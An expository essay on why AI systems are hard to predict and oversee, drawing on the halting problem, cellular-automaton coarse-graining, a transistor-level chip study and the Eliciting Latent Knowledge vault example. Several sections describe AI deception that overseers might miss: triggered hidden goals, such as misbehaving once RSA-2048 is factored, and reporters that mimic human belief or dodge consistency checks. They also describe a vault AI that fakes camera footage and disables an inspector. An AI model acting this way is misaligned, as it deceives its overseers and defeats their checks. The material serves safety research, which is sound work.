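The theory of computation limits what can be determined about programs. No checker can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If such a checker existed, a programmer could use it to write a program that takes any program's text, checks whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, the new program would stop exactly when the checker predicts that it won't, so the checker would be wrong about it. Rice's theorem extends this result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No method can decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

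Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) used the halting problem to argue that no universal AI safety checker exists. An AI could run an arbitrary program and start hurting people if that program stops. A checker that was right about every such AI would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out a weakness in this argument, since the same reasoning shows that no method can decide for every program whether it works as a calculator, and companies still make reliable calculators.

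Engineers can make reliable calculators because they choose designs they can check, so they don't have to judge arbitrary programs. This is less reassuring for trained networks, because nobody chose their weights to make them easy to analyse. But that results from how developers currently make AI systems, and the theorems do not imply it.

The theorems also concern programs that might run forever, but a single forward pass always ends because it goes through a fixed number of layers. If the input has a maximum length, the number of possible inputs is finite, so a checker could in principle run them all, though in practice there are far too many.

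Language models that work in a loop and store notes outside themselves are closer to the systems the theorems describe. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that such a model can imitate any computer program, and they put the burden on developers to show that their systems will not run arbitrary programs in ways that affect safety. Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, argues that some questions about any truly autonomous system are undecidable. However, the proof lets the agent use its surroundings as unlimited memory, and one of Azadi's lemmas implies that the same questions are decidable for systems with less computing power.

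Any real system has limited time to act. Krumm and Müller report a result by the physicist Seth Lloyd about systems that must decide within a time *T*. A program can predict all their decisions, but any general method of prediction must sometimes take longer than *T*. An overseer can always get the answer by running the system, but cannot count on getting it sooner. The overseer may also still be deciding whether to let the system run. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* notes that running a system to find out what it has learned is fine for a chess program but not for a potentially dangerous AI.

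### Predicting less than everything

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld replied to Wolfram in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) that scientists rarely want every detail. They looked for coarse-grainings, simpler descriptions that leave out chosen details and can be run forward without them.

One of their examples starts from rule 146, which makes a cell black only under the patterns 111, 100 and 001 and produces complex, apparently random rows. They divided the row into triplets and replaced each triplet with a single cell, black if all three cells were black and white otherwise. These larger cells turn out to follow rule 128, under which a cell is black only if all three cells above it are. Three steps of rule 146 correspond to one step of rule 128. In symbols, if *f* is a step of rule 146, *g* a step of rule 128 and *P* the grouping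 into triplets, then *P*(*f*(*f*(*f*(*a*)))) = *g*(*P*(*a*)) for every starting row *a*. Nine black cells show how it works:

| | Rule 146, in triplets | Grouped cells |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 000 111 111 111 000 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| After 1 step | 001 011 111 110 100 | |
| After 2 steps | 010 001 111 100 010 | |
| After 3 steps | 101 010 111 010 101 | 0 0 1 0 0 |

Applying rule 128 once to 01110 also gives 00100. The results match because, under rule 146, three adjacent black cells can come only from five adjacent black cells. The patterns 100 and 001 never produce more than two adjacent black cells. So a triplet can be solid black after three steps only if it and both neighbouring triplets were solid black at the start.

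The grouped description is exact, although it ignores which cells in the outer triplets are black. Under rule 146 itself, changing one of those cells can alter the later rows without limit. The grouped description stays correct but becomes less informative over time, because under rule 128 every finite black region shrinks until it vanishes. The grouped rows are soon blank, while rule 146 may continue to produce complicated patterns.

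Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The result is weaker than it sounds, because many of the rules were already simple and some of the coarse-grainings give almost no information. For rule 110, the one elementary rule they regarded as proven irreducible, they found a reduction to rule 0, which turns every cell white. The reduction works because rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010. If an observer marks each block of five cells black if it is 01010 and white otherwise, every block is white after the start. They themselves call the resulting behaviour trivial.

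They found no coarse-graining for rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, or for the mirror-image and colour-swapped versions of these four. In a longer paper two years later, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they suspect that they lacked the computing power to find one, and argue that almost every automaton has a coarse-graining at a large enough scale. The paper also gives an example that people can interpret, in which rule 184 represents cars on a one-lane road and each car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. Counting only the cars in each pair of spaces gives a three-colour automaton that tracks empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

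Wolfram accepts that such shortcuts exist. In *Can AI Solve Science?* he writes that an irreducible system always has infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", and that scientists concentrate on those. But the fact an overseer cares about may not lie in one of them.

### How exact a prediction has to be

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues more generally that irreducibility rules out only predictions that must cover all cases, extend over unlimited time or be perfectly precise. He compares three ways of counting bacteria that start from one cell and double every generation. Algorithm A adds one for each bacterium in each generation, which takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 additions for *n* generations. Algorithm B doubles the total once per generation, and algorithm C calculates 2<sup>*n*</sup> directly by repeated squaring. For 20 generations, A needs 1,048,575 additions, B needs 20 doublings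 and C needs about five multiplications, so simulating every bacterium is by far the slowest way to get the number.

If C did not exist and no algorithm could beat B in the long run, B might count as irreducible, but another algorithm might still beat it over short runs. Tabatabaei Ghomi describes a slower version of B whose work still grows in proportion to *n*. For up to about ten generations, even the clumsy algorithm A finishes before this slower version and could predict its result. Formal definitions of irreducibility compare how the work grows as *n* becomes very large, but people usually want predictions over a limited period.

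He adds that predictions can be more or less successful, as weather forecasts are. A common measure, the Brier score, runs from 0 for a forecaster who is always certain and right to 2 for one who is always certain and wrong. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time scores 0.48 if they claim 60% confidence and 0.66 if they claim 90%.

Tabatabaei Ghomi is right that imperfect prediction is still prediction. But a coarse prediction helps an overseer only if its errors are not in the dangerous cases, and an average score can be very good even when they are. If a model deceives its users in 3 out of 10,000 conversations, a forecaster who always predicts honesty with complete confidence gets a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0006 but misses every deception.

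### Knowing who will win but not how

The makers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict which move it would play next, but they could predict that it would try to win. Yampolskiy uses this as an example of unpredictability, and also quotes writers who see it as a limit on unpredictability. These writers call it Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge. As a player gets stronger, a weaker observer becomes less sure of its moves but more sure of the result, because a strong player adapts to whatever the opponent does, so very different games end the same way.

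Knowing that an AI's goals are good is the hardest part of the problem, according to Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. They are responding to the view that overseers who know this don't need to predict what the AI will do. A robot trained to find a red square in a maze may have learned to solve mazes, or it may have learned to aim for red floors, in which case it might start painting the ground once someone gives it paint. Either robot would behave the same way in training. With Deep Blue, the rules of chess defined winning, and anyone could check the result after a few hours. Overseers of a general-purpose model have to infer its goal from its behaviour, even though they wanted to know the goal in order to predict that behaviour.

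If the model does have a hidden goal and is capable enough, it might reach that goal by many different routes, as in the chess case. Blocking the routes an overseer has thought of may therefore not change the result.

### Whether "will it deceive?" has a coarse description

Cellular automata show that an observer can run a system and know its parts completely but still be able to predict little of its behaviour. Anyone can compute row 1,000 of rule 30 from a given starting row and know exactly what causes each cell's colour, but they generally have to run the rule again to learn the full effect of changing one cell.

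Even for rule 30, though, we can predict some things about starting rows that nobody has run. A change in one cell cannot affect a cell 1,000 places away in fewer than 1,000 steps, because influence travels at most one cell per step. Overseers can sometimes get similar guarantees about an AI from the design of the system around it. For example, if that system gives the AI no way to send email, the AI will not send any, however complicated its reasoning.

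Deception is harder to exclude this way, because a model can deceive through the same text channel that makes it useful. The overseer would need a description that leaves out most of the computation but still separates honest from deceptive behaviour. Under Israeli and Goldenfeld's method, a description that treats two situations as the same must also treat their results as the same. Suppose an overseer sorts inputs into "ordinary requests" and "requests for dangerous help", and a model deceives people only when an ordinary request contains a certain trigger. Two requests with the same label can then have different results, so the description fails. The overseer could fix it by adding the trigger, but would first have to learn that the trigger exists.

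Sorting the model's outputs is also hard, because a sentence such as "All the tests passed" may be true, an honest mistake or a lie. To tell a lie from a mistake, the overseer has to know what information the model had and how it used it, which may require interpreting the model's activations.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper offers a more hopeful comparison. It describes a chaotic system that ends up in one of two regions and moves unpredictably within it. A coarse description is still enough to predict which region the system will stay in. If a tendency to deceive is similarly stable, appearing in many kinds of conversation and surviving changes of wording, overseers might detect it without being able to predict a single sentence. But they might need almost as much detail as the model uses if the tendency depends on a rare combination of circumstances.

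Even if a model's computation is irreducible as a whole, some of its properties, possibly including deception, may be predictable without running every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld imagine an automaton in which every cell holds both a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The whole system is irreducible, but the digits are easy to predict if you ignore the letters. Deception may be predictable in this way in some models but not in others. Some functions, such as cryptographic hash functions, are designed to have no helpful regularities, but researchers have had some success in estimating the average output of small trained networks from their weights, without running them on samples.

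Finding the right description is also much harder for a neural network. The eight possible triplets of black and white cells can be sorted into two non-empty classes in only 254 ways, and a computer can check each way against all 512 arrangements of nine cells. A large model has billions of activations and far too many inputs to run, so overseers cannot try every description or confirm one by checking every case.

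## A computer chip simulated down to every transistor

Engineers have a short, accurate description of how a computer processor works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to that description, given a complete simulation of the chip. They used the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor; a nearly identical version ran the Atari Video Computer System, an early games console. A group called Visual6502 had already photographed the silicon and traced the wiring to map the chip's 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) and the connections between them. A program based on the map calculates the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run real games. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten seconds each, with nobody playing, and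 treated each game as a behaviour, as if the chip were an animal.

The chip's simulation produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second with nothing missing, so it doesn't have the data shortage that neuroscientists often blame for slow progress. Jonas and Kording could break any transistor, restart the game and compare the results. The chip has one type of transistor, whereas the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. Because computer science students learn how processors work, the researchers could also check their findings against the right answer. An overseer with white-box access to an AI has similarly complete data and the same freedom to intervene, but has no known account of how the AI works to check findings against.

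### The answer they were looking for

A processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. If the instruction is to add two numbers held in registers, which are small stores inside the chip, the instruction decoder turns it into electrical signals that connect those registers to the arithmetic logic unit, the part that does arithmetic. The result goes into a register, and a later instruction may copy it to memory.

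The arithmetic logic unit contains an adder made of one-bit adders. Each one-bit adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. A one-bit adder that receives 1 and 1 outputs 0 and carries 1, because 1 + 1 is 10 in binary. Someone watching its transistors would see switches open and close but would not know that the wires stood for digits. The same adder might update the score at one moment and a character's position at the next, so its transistors are not specific to Donkey Kong.

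The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of understanding a system such as a chip. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds prices. At the algorithmic level, it might write numbers in decimal, add the last digits first and carry where necessary. At the implementation level, it does this with gears or silicon. In a chip, the cycle of fetching and decoding instructions belongs to the algorithmic level and the transistors to the implementation level. Engineers know several ways to build an adder, and a record of one chip's transistors does not show which details every adder needs and which are specific to that design.

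Zhonghao He and colleagues apply Marr's levels to AI deception. An overseer could ask under what conditions a model lies, how it represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and which parts of the network are involved. The researchers observed in 2024 that most research had focused on locating those parts.

### What each method found

Jonas and Kording damaged the chip one transistor at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the three games still drew their first picture. Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while damaging any one of another 1,565 stopped none. A further 200 transistors were each necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. (These published counts add up to one more than the chip's 3,510 transistors.) If the chip were an animal, researchers might take the 186 for parts specialised in one behaviour, such as "Donkey Kong transistors".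 Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations that a particular game may or may not need.

Neuroscientists also plot tuning curves, which show how a neuron's activity varies with some feature of what the animal sees. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightness levels. But the five transistors they present have no direct role in setting the brightness, and their activity probably varied because the chip was doing different things at different stages of the game.

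Most pairs among 64 transistors showed little or no correlation, yet a model that treated the transistors as independent was bad at predicting how many would switch on together. Neurons show the same pattern, and researchers often take it as a clue to how neurons interact, but the chip's transistors produce it through very simple interactions.

Jonas and Kording then averaged the activity in several regions of the chip and tested whether one region's past activity helped predict another's, a method called Granger causality. The method correctly suggested that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In the game Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

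Finally, Jonas and Kording used dimension reduction, which approximates a large set of recordings by combining a few underlying signals. They extracted six signals from the activity of all the transistors. One followed the chip's clock, and another followed the switch between reading and writing memory. They could identify these two only by comparing the six signals with 25 others whose purpose they already knew. None of the methods revealed the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions.

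### Objections

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that the audience was split when Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT. An obvious objection is that brains are slower and noisier than chips, do far more things at once, and evolved rather than being designed by a small team. Jonas and Kording agree that people should be careful about generalising, but see little reason why methods that fail on a simple processor should work on a brain.

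The comparison with AI has a different weakness, because overseers already understand the chips that run a model and the arithmetic in each layer. They don't understand what the trained weights make that arithmetic do, so the weights are more like the game than the processor. Someone with a perfect diagram of the 6502 would still have to work out how Donkey Kong determines where a barrel rolls. The study therefore can't establish how hard a trained network is to understand, but it shows that investigators with complete data and unlimited experiments can still be far from an answer, even when one exists and fits in a textbook.

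Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues accept the result in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* but argue that the investigation started in the wrong place. In their view, ten seconds of a game that nobody is playing hardly counts as behaviour, and even a recording of a full game would not have helped without a hypothesis about what the chip has to do. An engineer copying the console would first study how the figures move, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and only then look for the parts responsible. Marr likewise compared studying perception through neurons to studying a bird's flight through its feathers.

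Barn owls locate sounds in the dark using small differences in when a sound reaches each ear. In 1948 Jeffress proposed that a brain could delay the signals from the two ears by various amounts and have neurons that respond only when both signals arrive together. Whichever neuron responds then indicates the sound's direction. Later experiments largely confirmed this in barn owls, and it is hard to imagine anyone recognising the mechanism without the theory. But gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm, so even a good theory of the task needs to be checked in each system.

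Jonas and Kording concede much of this. They write that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them, and that they would have learned more from breaking transistors if they had controlled which code the chip was running. An overseer can work this way only if they already suspect a particular kind of deception.

Better interventions have also helped somewhat. Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, briefly changed individual transistors in the same chip and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle. In one stretch of activity, they found about 300 causal links among about 36,000 transistor pairs. They trained a neural network on links from one half of the chip, and it identified links in the other half from ordinary recordings better than Granger causality did. This gives a more reliable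 map of how transistors influence each other, but it does not group the transistors into registers and adders.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, removed parts in combination. They studied a network of 19 artificial neurons and 51 connections that they had evolved to play Space Invaders. Removing neuron 0 made little difference to the network's score, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself lowered the score more than any other single cut. Testing about 70,000 combinations led them to the neuron and one of its inputs. Neuron 0 stood for "no action". The input excited it and the self-connection inhibited it, so without the self-connection the player froze. Removing the whole neuron also removed the "no action" signal, so the player did not freeze.

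Fakhar and Hilgetag learned from the combined tests where to look, but they had to study the neurons' activity to learn what the parts did. Testing every combination also quickly becomes impractical as the number of parts grows. There are 524,288 possible combinations of 19 neurons and more than 10<sup>1,056</sup> of 3,510 transistors, so researchers can test only a sample.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe the same gap in research on AI models. Removing part of a model can show that a behaviour depends on that part without showing what operation the part performs. Other parts may also partly compensate for the loss. They recommend first stating the supposed operation, then predicting which later quantities should change and which should not.

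### Simulations that led to new discoveries

Simulation has produced more impressive results in biology. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of 127,400 neurons in a fruit fly's brain, built from a map of their connections and predictions of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. Each simulated neuron adds up incoming signals, which fade over time, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The researchers took almost all the settings from earlier work and adjusted only one number, the strength per synapse (a junction between neurons).

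In a simulation of a fly's neurons, researchers activated those that taste sugar and watched the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. By activating and silencing other neurons, they found 47 that respond to sugar and can trigger the movement, 14 of which also seemed necessary for it. Sugar triggered the motor neuron in every simulation that used the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 when the strengths were shuffled.

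The simulation also led to the discovery that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e suppresses feeding unless the sugar signal is strong. Earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to weak salt. Shiu and colleagues saw the new result first in the simulation and then in real flies, when they activated the neurons with light.

Of the model's 164 testable predictions, 91% were correct. That figure makes the model look slightly better than it is, because it includes a test of 106 cell types, of which only 14 made real flies extend the proboscis. Answering "no" every time would have scored 87% on that test. The model scored 95% on it and 84% on the other predictions. Some errors came from things the model left out, such as chemicals that change how neurons respond. Its neurons also never fire at rest, so it cannot show what happens when one neuron silences another that is normally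 active.

The fly model succeeded partly because the researchers knew what the circuit's inputs and outputs meant. They could ask which neurons control feeding, then check the answer in an animal. But learning which parts matter and what happens when they change explains less than the engineers' account of the 6502 does. The chip simulation was accurate enough to run the games, but Jonas and Kording still lacked that account. Overseers can run the AI itself, so inaccuracy isn't what keeps them from understanding it either. The fly study is more useful to them as an example of how to narrow a huge network down to a few candidate parts for a well-defined behaviour.

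Work on zebrafish shows how much a wiring map can contribute. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes a simple simulation of eye control, based on one fish's wiring, that correctly predicted how strongly groups of neurons respond to eye position in recordings from 20 fish. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used a simulated zebrafish for a stricter test, because they knew its true mechanism, as Jonas and Kording knew the chip's. Its circuit of 36 units turns moving patterns into swimming. A language model wrote and revised programs to predict the units' activity under three patterns of motion, and a fourth was kept for testing.

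The best program was almost perfect on the familiar patterns but did badly on the fourth. It relied on connections within one layer that do not exist in the true circuit, using them as a memory in place of the visual signal. The researchers then told the language model how the circuit was organised and which connections existed, but not how strong they were. The best new program did far better on the fourth pattern and recovered which connections excite and which inhibit, along with their relative strengths. Its error in reconstructing these influences was more than 30 times smaller than the earlier program's.

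Jonas and Kording also had a complete wiring map, but they were looking for a higher-level description of 3,510 unlabelled parts, whereas Lueckmann and colleagues were looking for the influences among 36 units that biologists had already named and grouped. An AI's overseers already have most of what the zebrafish search had to recover, because the AI's weights are its connection strengths. The failure on the fourth pattern is more relevant to them, because an explanation of a model can predict its behaviour on familiar kinds of input and still be wrong about how it works.

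### The chip on the four questions

The simulation shows exactly what the chip will do on a given input, though at 1,000 clock cycles a second it is too slow to play a game for long.

Jonas and Kording could not have used any of the neuroscience methods to predict what the chip would do with a fourth game, and they doubted that even the results of their damage experiments would carry over. The engineers' description applies to every program, but it explains only one instruction at a time, so an engineer would usually also have to run a long game to find out how it ends.

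Jonas and Kording could measure the effect of breaking any transistor but could not say what the transistor was for. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) responds to their study with a demanding test of understanding, in which a short description must let someone predict the smallest change that would turn the system's present behaviour into a desired one. For example, an engineer who wanted the chip's sums to come out one too high would change the signal on the wire that carries a 1 into the adder's last digit. Someone with only the list of damaged transistors would have to try different changes until one worked.

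The study does not directly test whether these methods would find a hidden harmful function, as experiments with planted behaviours in AI models do, because nobody had hidden one in the chip. But 1,565 transistors seemed to make no difference when damaged, and some of them may matter only for instructions that the three games did not use while starting up. If a harmful function depended on such instructions, its transistors could have been among the 1,565, and the damage tests would not have distinguished them from transistors the chip can do without.

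## A vault run by an AI whose knowledge the overseer cannot read

An overseer who runs an AI may get a fully accurate prediction and still not learn the one fact they care about. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with a thought experiment about a vault. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on AI safety, published the report. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to get a model to report information that it uses but that does not appear in its output.

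### What the predicted video leaves out

The vault holds a diamond, a camera and so much machinery for stopping thieves that its owner cannot operate it. The owner trains an AI to operate it instead. The AI's main part is a predictor, a network that takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera would record next. People judge some of these predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. The AI searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video the second model scores highest.

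People can follow some plans step by step, but many are far too complicated, so they have to judge those by the video. Suppose plan A stops a thief, while plan B lets the thief take the diamond and put a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. Both videos show a diamond on its pedestal, so both plans get full marks and the search does not favor plan A over plan B.

The overseer can run the predictor on plan B any number of times, and each run will correctly predict a video of a diamond, but the overseer still won't know whether the diamond is in the room. The predictor must take account of the screen, because without the screen the camera would show an empty pedestal. So the information is probably somewhere in the activations, but nothing marks it as being about a screen. In the Chinese room, an overseer had an advantage over Searle's man because they could read the answers.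 Here the overseer can also read the output, but it misleads them by showing a diamond when the pedestal is empty.

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what it means for a predictor to "know" something, but one sign they list is that a feature of its computation reliably tracks the fact and improves its predictions. A network can have such a feature whether or not it has a mind.

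More cameras would help only until the search found a plan that fooled all of them. The owner could also send someone to look, but in the worst case the AI's plan would incapacitate the inspector and fake the report.

### Two reporters with the same score

The proposed solution is a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An overseer who got honest answers could reject plan B without understanding how the thief had managed it.

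The obvious way to train a reporter is on cases people are sure about. A weak AI operates the vault, so any theft or tampering is easy to see. People answer questions about what happened, and training rewards the reporter for giving the same answers. The hope is that it will keep answering honestly when the plans become too complicated for people to check. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible because the predictor has already worked out what is happening, and the reporter may only have to put it into words.

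But at least two kinds of reporter would get a perfect score. A direct translator converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

To make the difference precise, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which variables depend on which. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The person might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator searches the predictor's points for the diamond and sets the person's variable to match. The human simulator takes only the video and the list of actions from the predictor, then reasons from them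 as the person would.

Their answers to "Is the diamond in the room?" differ in just one of these cases:

| What happens | Human answer used in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond plainly stays put | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief plainly takes it | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and clumsily covers the camera | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a screen that nobody can detect | None available | No | Yes |

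Because both reporters match every training answer, training could produce either one. A million more examples like the first three would not help, and might even favor the human simulator. People will mislabel some of them, and the human simulator would reproduce those mistakes, while the direct translator's correct answers would be marked wrong. Testing a finished reporter on cases with known answers does not show which kind it is, because both kinds answer those cases correctly. A lie detector built on activations might fail for the same reason if researchers train it only on statements they can check.

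Christiano and colleagues agree that real networks do not reason with Bayes nets, but argue that a reliable method should at least work in this simple case. They look for methods that succeed however the predictor works. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which it fails. Such a counterexample shows that a method could fail, but gives little evidence of how often it would. Honest answering may generalise well in practice, but an overseer could not confirm that by checking answers, because the doubtful cases are the ones that people cannot check.

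### Better answers to train on

One proposed fix is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the true answers. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could discover. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates this observer wrongly says the diamond is safe, while the direct translator answers correctly.

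The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks for all 100 flaws. It would match every answer the operator gave, but it would fail if the AI found an attack based on physics that no person knows, such as a way to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. The operator could never have demonstrated that attack on purpose, so the training data would not include it.

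### Penalties for the wrong kind of reporter

Developers could instead look for a feature of the human simulator to penalise in training, such as its complexity. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, whereas the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's variables to human concepts, so a penalty for complexity might favour the translator.

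This fails if the predictor is large enough, as Christiano and colleagues show with the Game of Life, a two-dimensional grid in which each cell is live or dead depending on its own state and its eight neighbours' states at the previous step. The predictor tracks individual cells. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, while a human simulator only has to store how the objects behave. As the number of cells in each object increases, the translator's dictionary grows in proportion, but the description of the objects' behaviour grows more slowly. Beyond some size the human simulator is simpler, so the penalty favours it.

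The people's objects are a coarse-graining of the grid, like Israeli and Goldenfeld's triplets. Even when the overseer is familiar with a coarse description, the rule that connects it to the cells can be too long to find, or to prefer over shorter rules.

Another penalty would favour reporters that can answer from the early stages of the predictor's computation. A direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, whereas a human simulator generally has to wait for the whole video. This fails if the thief first rigs the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the thief may not take it. A reporter that predicts what people will believe can therefore answer "yes" before an honest reporter can tell whether the diamond is safe.

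Overseers could also compare a reporter's answers across many runs. Suppose a plan involves repeatedly reading one memory location, which corrupts the camera in a way people do not understand. The predictor gives tampering a 49% chance and a successful defence of the diamond an independent 1% chance, so the diamond looks safe in about half of the predicted videos. People would give each event a 1% chance, so when the diamond looks safe they consider the two explanations equally likely. A human simulator copies this reasoning. It reports each event in about 25% of all runs, but almost never both together. Independent events with those frequencies would coincide in about 6% of runs. A direct translator would report tampering in 49% of runs, a successful defence in 1%, and both in about 0.5%, as expected of independent events.

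Christiano and colleagues give the counterexample of a reporter that works out which correlations the overseers will check and adjusts its answers to remove them. With a large enough predictor, this might take less computation than translating honestly. They call this argument far from conclusive. Consistency checks seem more promising than a penalty for complexity alone, because a dishonest reporter has to keep its answers consistent across cases it cannot predict.

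The Alignment Research Center later held a prize for new proposals, and its *ELK prize results* describes one that rewards reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state. The idea is appealing because a human simulator uses only the video and the actions, so its answers should not change when something off camera does. But it could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among explanations that a person would think consistent with the video. Its answers would then vary a lot without giving the overseer any more information about the diamond.

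### Reading the predictor directly

Overseers with white-box access could also study the predictor themselves. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving humanity the code of the simulation we live in, a computer that can run it, and a program that turns the result into video of people walking around. Working out the rules by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years. Finding which parts of the code correspond to familiar objects might take only a few years. People could watch the simulation step forward, and the right match might "click into place".

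Being able to run a system is valuable partly because each run can test a proposed match. But a wrong match can feel convincing, and Christiano and colleagues want a description of how people would recognise the right one. In an easy case, a single neuron might be active exactly when the diamond is in the room. The overseer would still have to rule out that the neuron instead tracks whether people will think the diamond is there, perhaps by studying its connections to other neurons. In the hardest cases, the rule for reading "diamond" from the activations is more complicated than the predictor itself, and a rule that flexible could produce whatever pattern the investigators hoped to find.

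### Informed oversight

The vault grew out of a problem that Paul Christiano had earlier called informed oversight, in which an overseer trains an agent by rewarding its good actions. Even an overseer who is smarter than the agent may reward a bad action by mistake. For example, an agent asked to write an original story could copy one after reading a single obscure book, and the overseer might have to search every book in existence to catch it.

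*Informed oversight*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, points out that an overseer watching the agent think would have to understand something about how the agent's mind is organised, and asks for a solution that assumes less. Showing the overseer everything the agent observes is not enough either, because the agent may have drawn conclusions from it that the overseer has not.

Christiano requires the overseer to know whatever the computation it oversees knows. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he calls a question-answering system "ascription universal" if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. An overseer meets this standard if we should still accept its answer to any question, even over our own opinion, whatever we learn about the computation's beliefs.

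If an overseer meets this condition, a short argument suggests that its rewards will be sound:

1. The overseer rewards each action according to how good it expects the results to be.
2. The agent chooses the action with the highest reward, so the overseer expects that action to turn out best.
3. We trust the overseer's judgement over the agent's, so nothing the agent knows would lead us to prefer a different action.

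The second step assumes that the agent keeps choosing this way in situations unlike its training.

The condition also requires a way to tell what a computation believes. Asking it is not enough, because a deceptive agent would lie. Investigators could read beliefs from its code and memory, but some ways of reading them are absurd. For example, a program that answers "yes" to every question will answer "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but nobody would think it knows any mathematics. The definition excludes unreasonable readings without saying exactly which ones are unreasonable.

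The condition might require much less than a full account of how a model works. Linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data, probably contains no knowledge its user lacks, even if the user could not have found the best formula by hand.

But an overseer could know everything an agent knows and still miss a danger. An agent might behave well until it sees that someone has factored RSA-2048, the product of two enormous prime numbers. Until then it would have no plan to misbehave, so the overseer would find none. The overseer also couldn't easily test the agent, because a convincing test would have to include the factors, which are hard to find. Christiano suggests searching over descriptions of situations, such as "the agent sees that RSA-2048 has been factored", instead of over complete inputs. To do this, the overseer would have to know how the agent represents such a situation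 internally.

### Oversight split into small fragments

An overseer can hardly know everything a model knows if the model is more capable than any person. Christiano proposes building a better-informed overseer through iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives them to AI assistants and combines the answers. Developers then train a new assistant to imitate the whole team, and repeat the process with the improved assistants. In the idealised version, an enormous tree of people answers the question, each handling one small part. *Towards formalizing universality* asks whether large enough teams could carry out reasoning of any complexity, or whether some reasoning works but is fundamentally beyond human understanding.

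Developers also have a security reason to make the parts small. A long document might contain something that manipulates its reader, and a worker who sees only short, simple messages is easier to protect. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, which credits comments by the researcher Wei Dai, calls this low-bandwidth oversight, as opposed to high-bandwidth oversight, where each person sees much more.

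A worker who sees very little of the computation is much like the man in Searle's Chinese room. In the vault, one worker might compare two activations and another might check a list of memory addresses. Both could do their jobs perfectly without knowing that the work concerned a diamond. Developers want people in the process for their judgement and common sense, but workers can make little use of either if they cannot tell what the task is about.

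One reply resembles the systems reply to Searle. The overseer is the whole team, so the team's final answer must be well informed, but no single worker has to understand it. This fairly answers the comparison with Searle's man, but the person who receives the final answer still has to trust the procedure. Dneprov's Professor Zarubin could trust his stadium, and notice when it went wrong, because he had written the program. People may understand the team's procedure as he did if they design how it splits up questions, but they will not if the workers follow methods that training found and nobody can explain.

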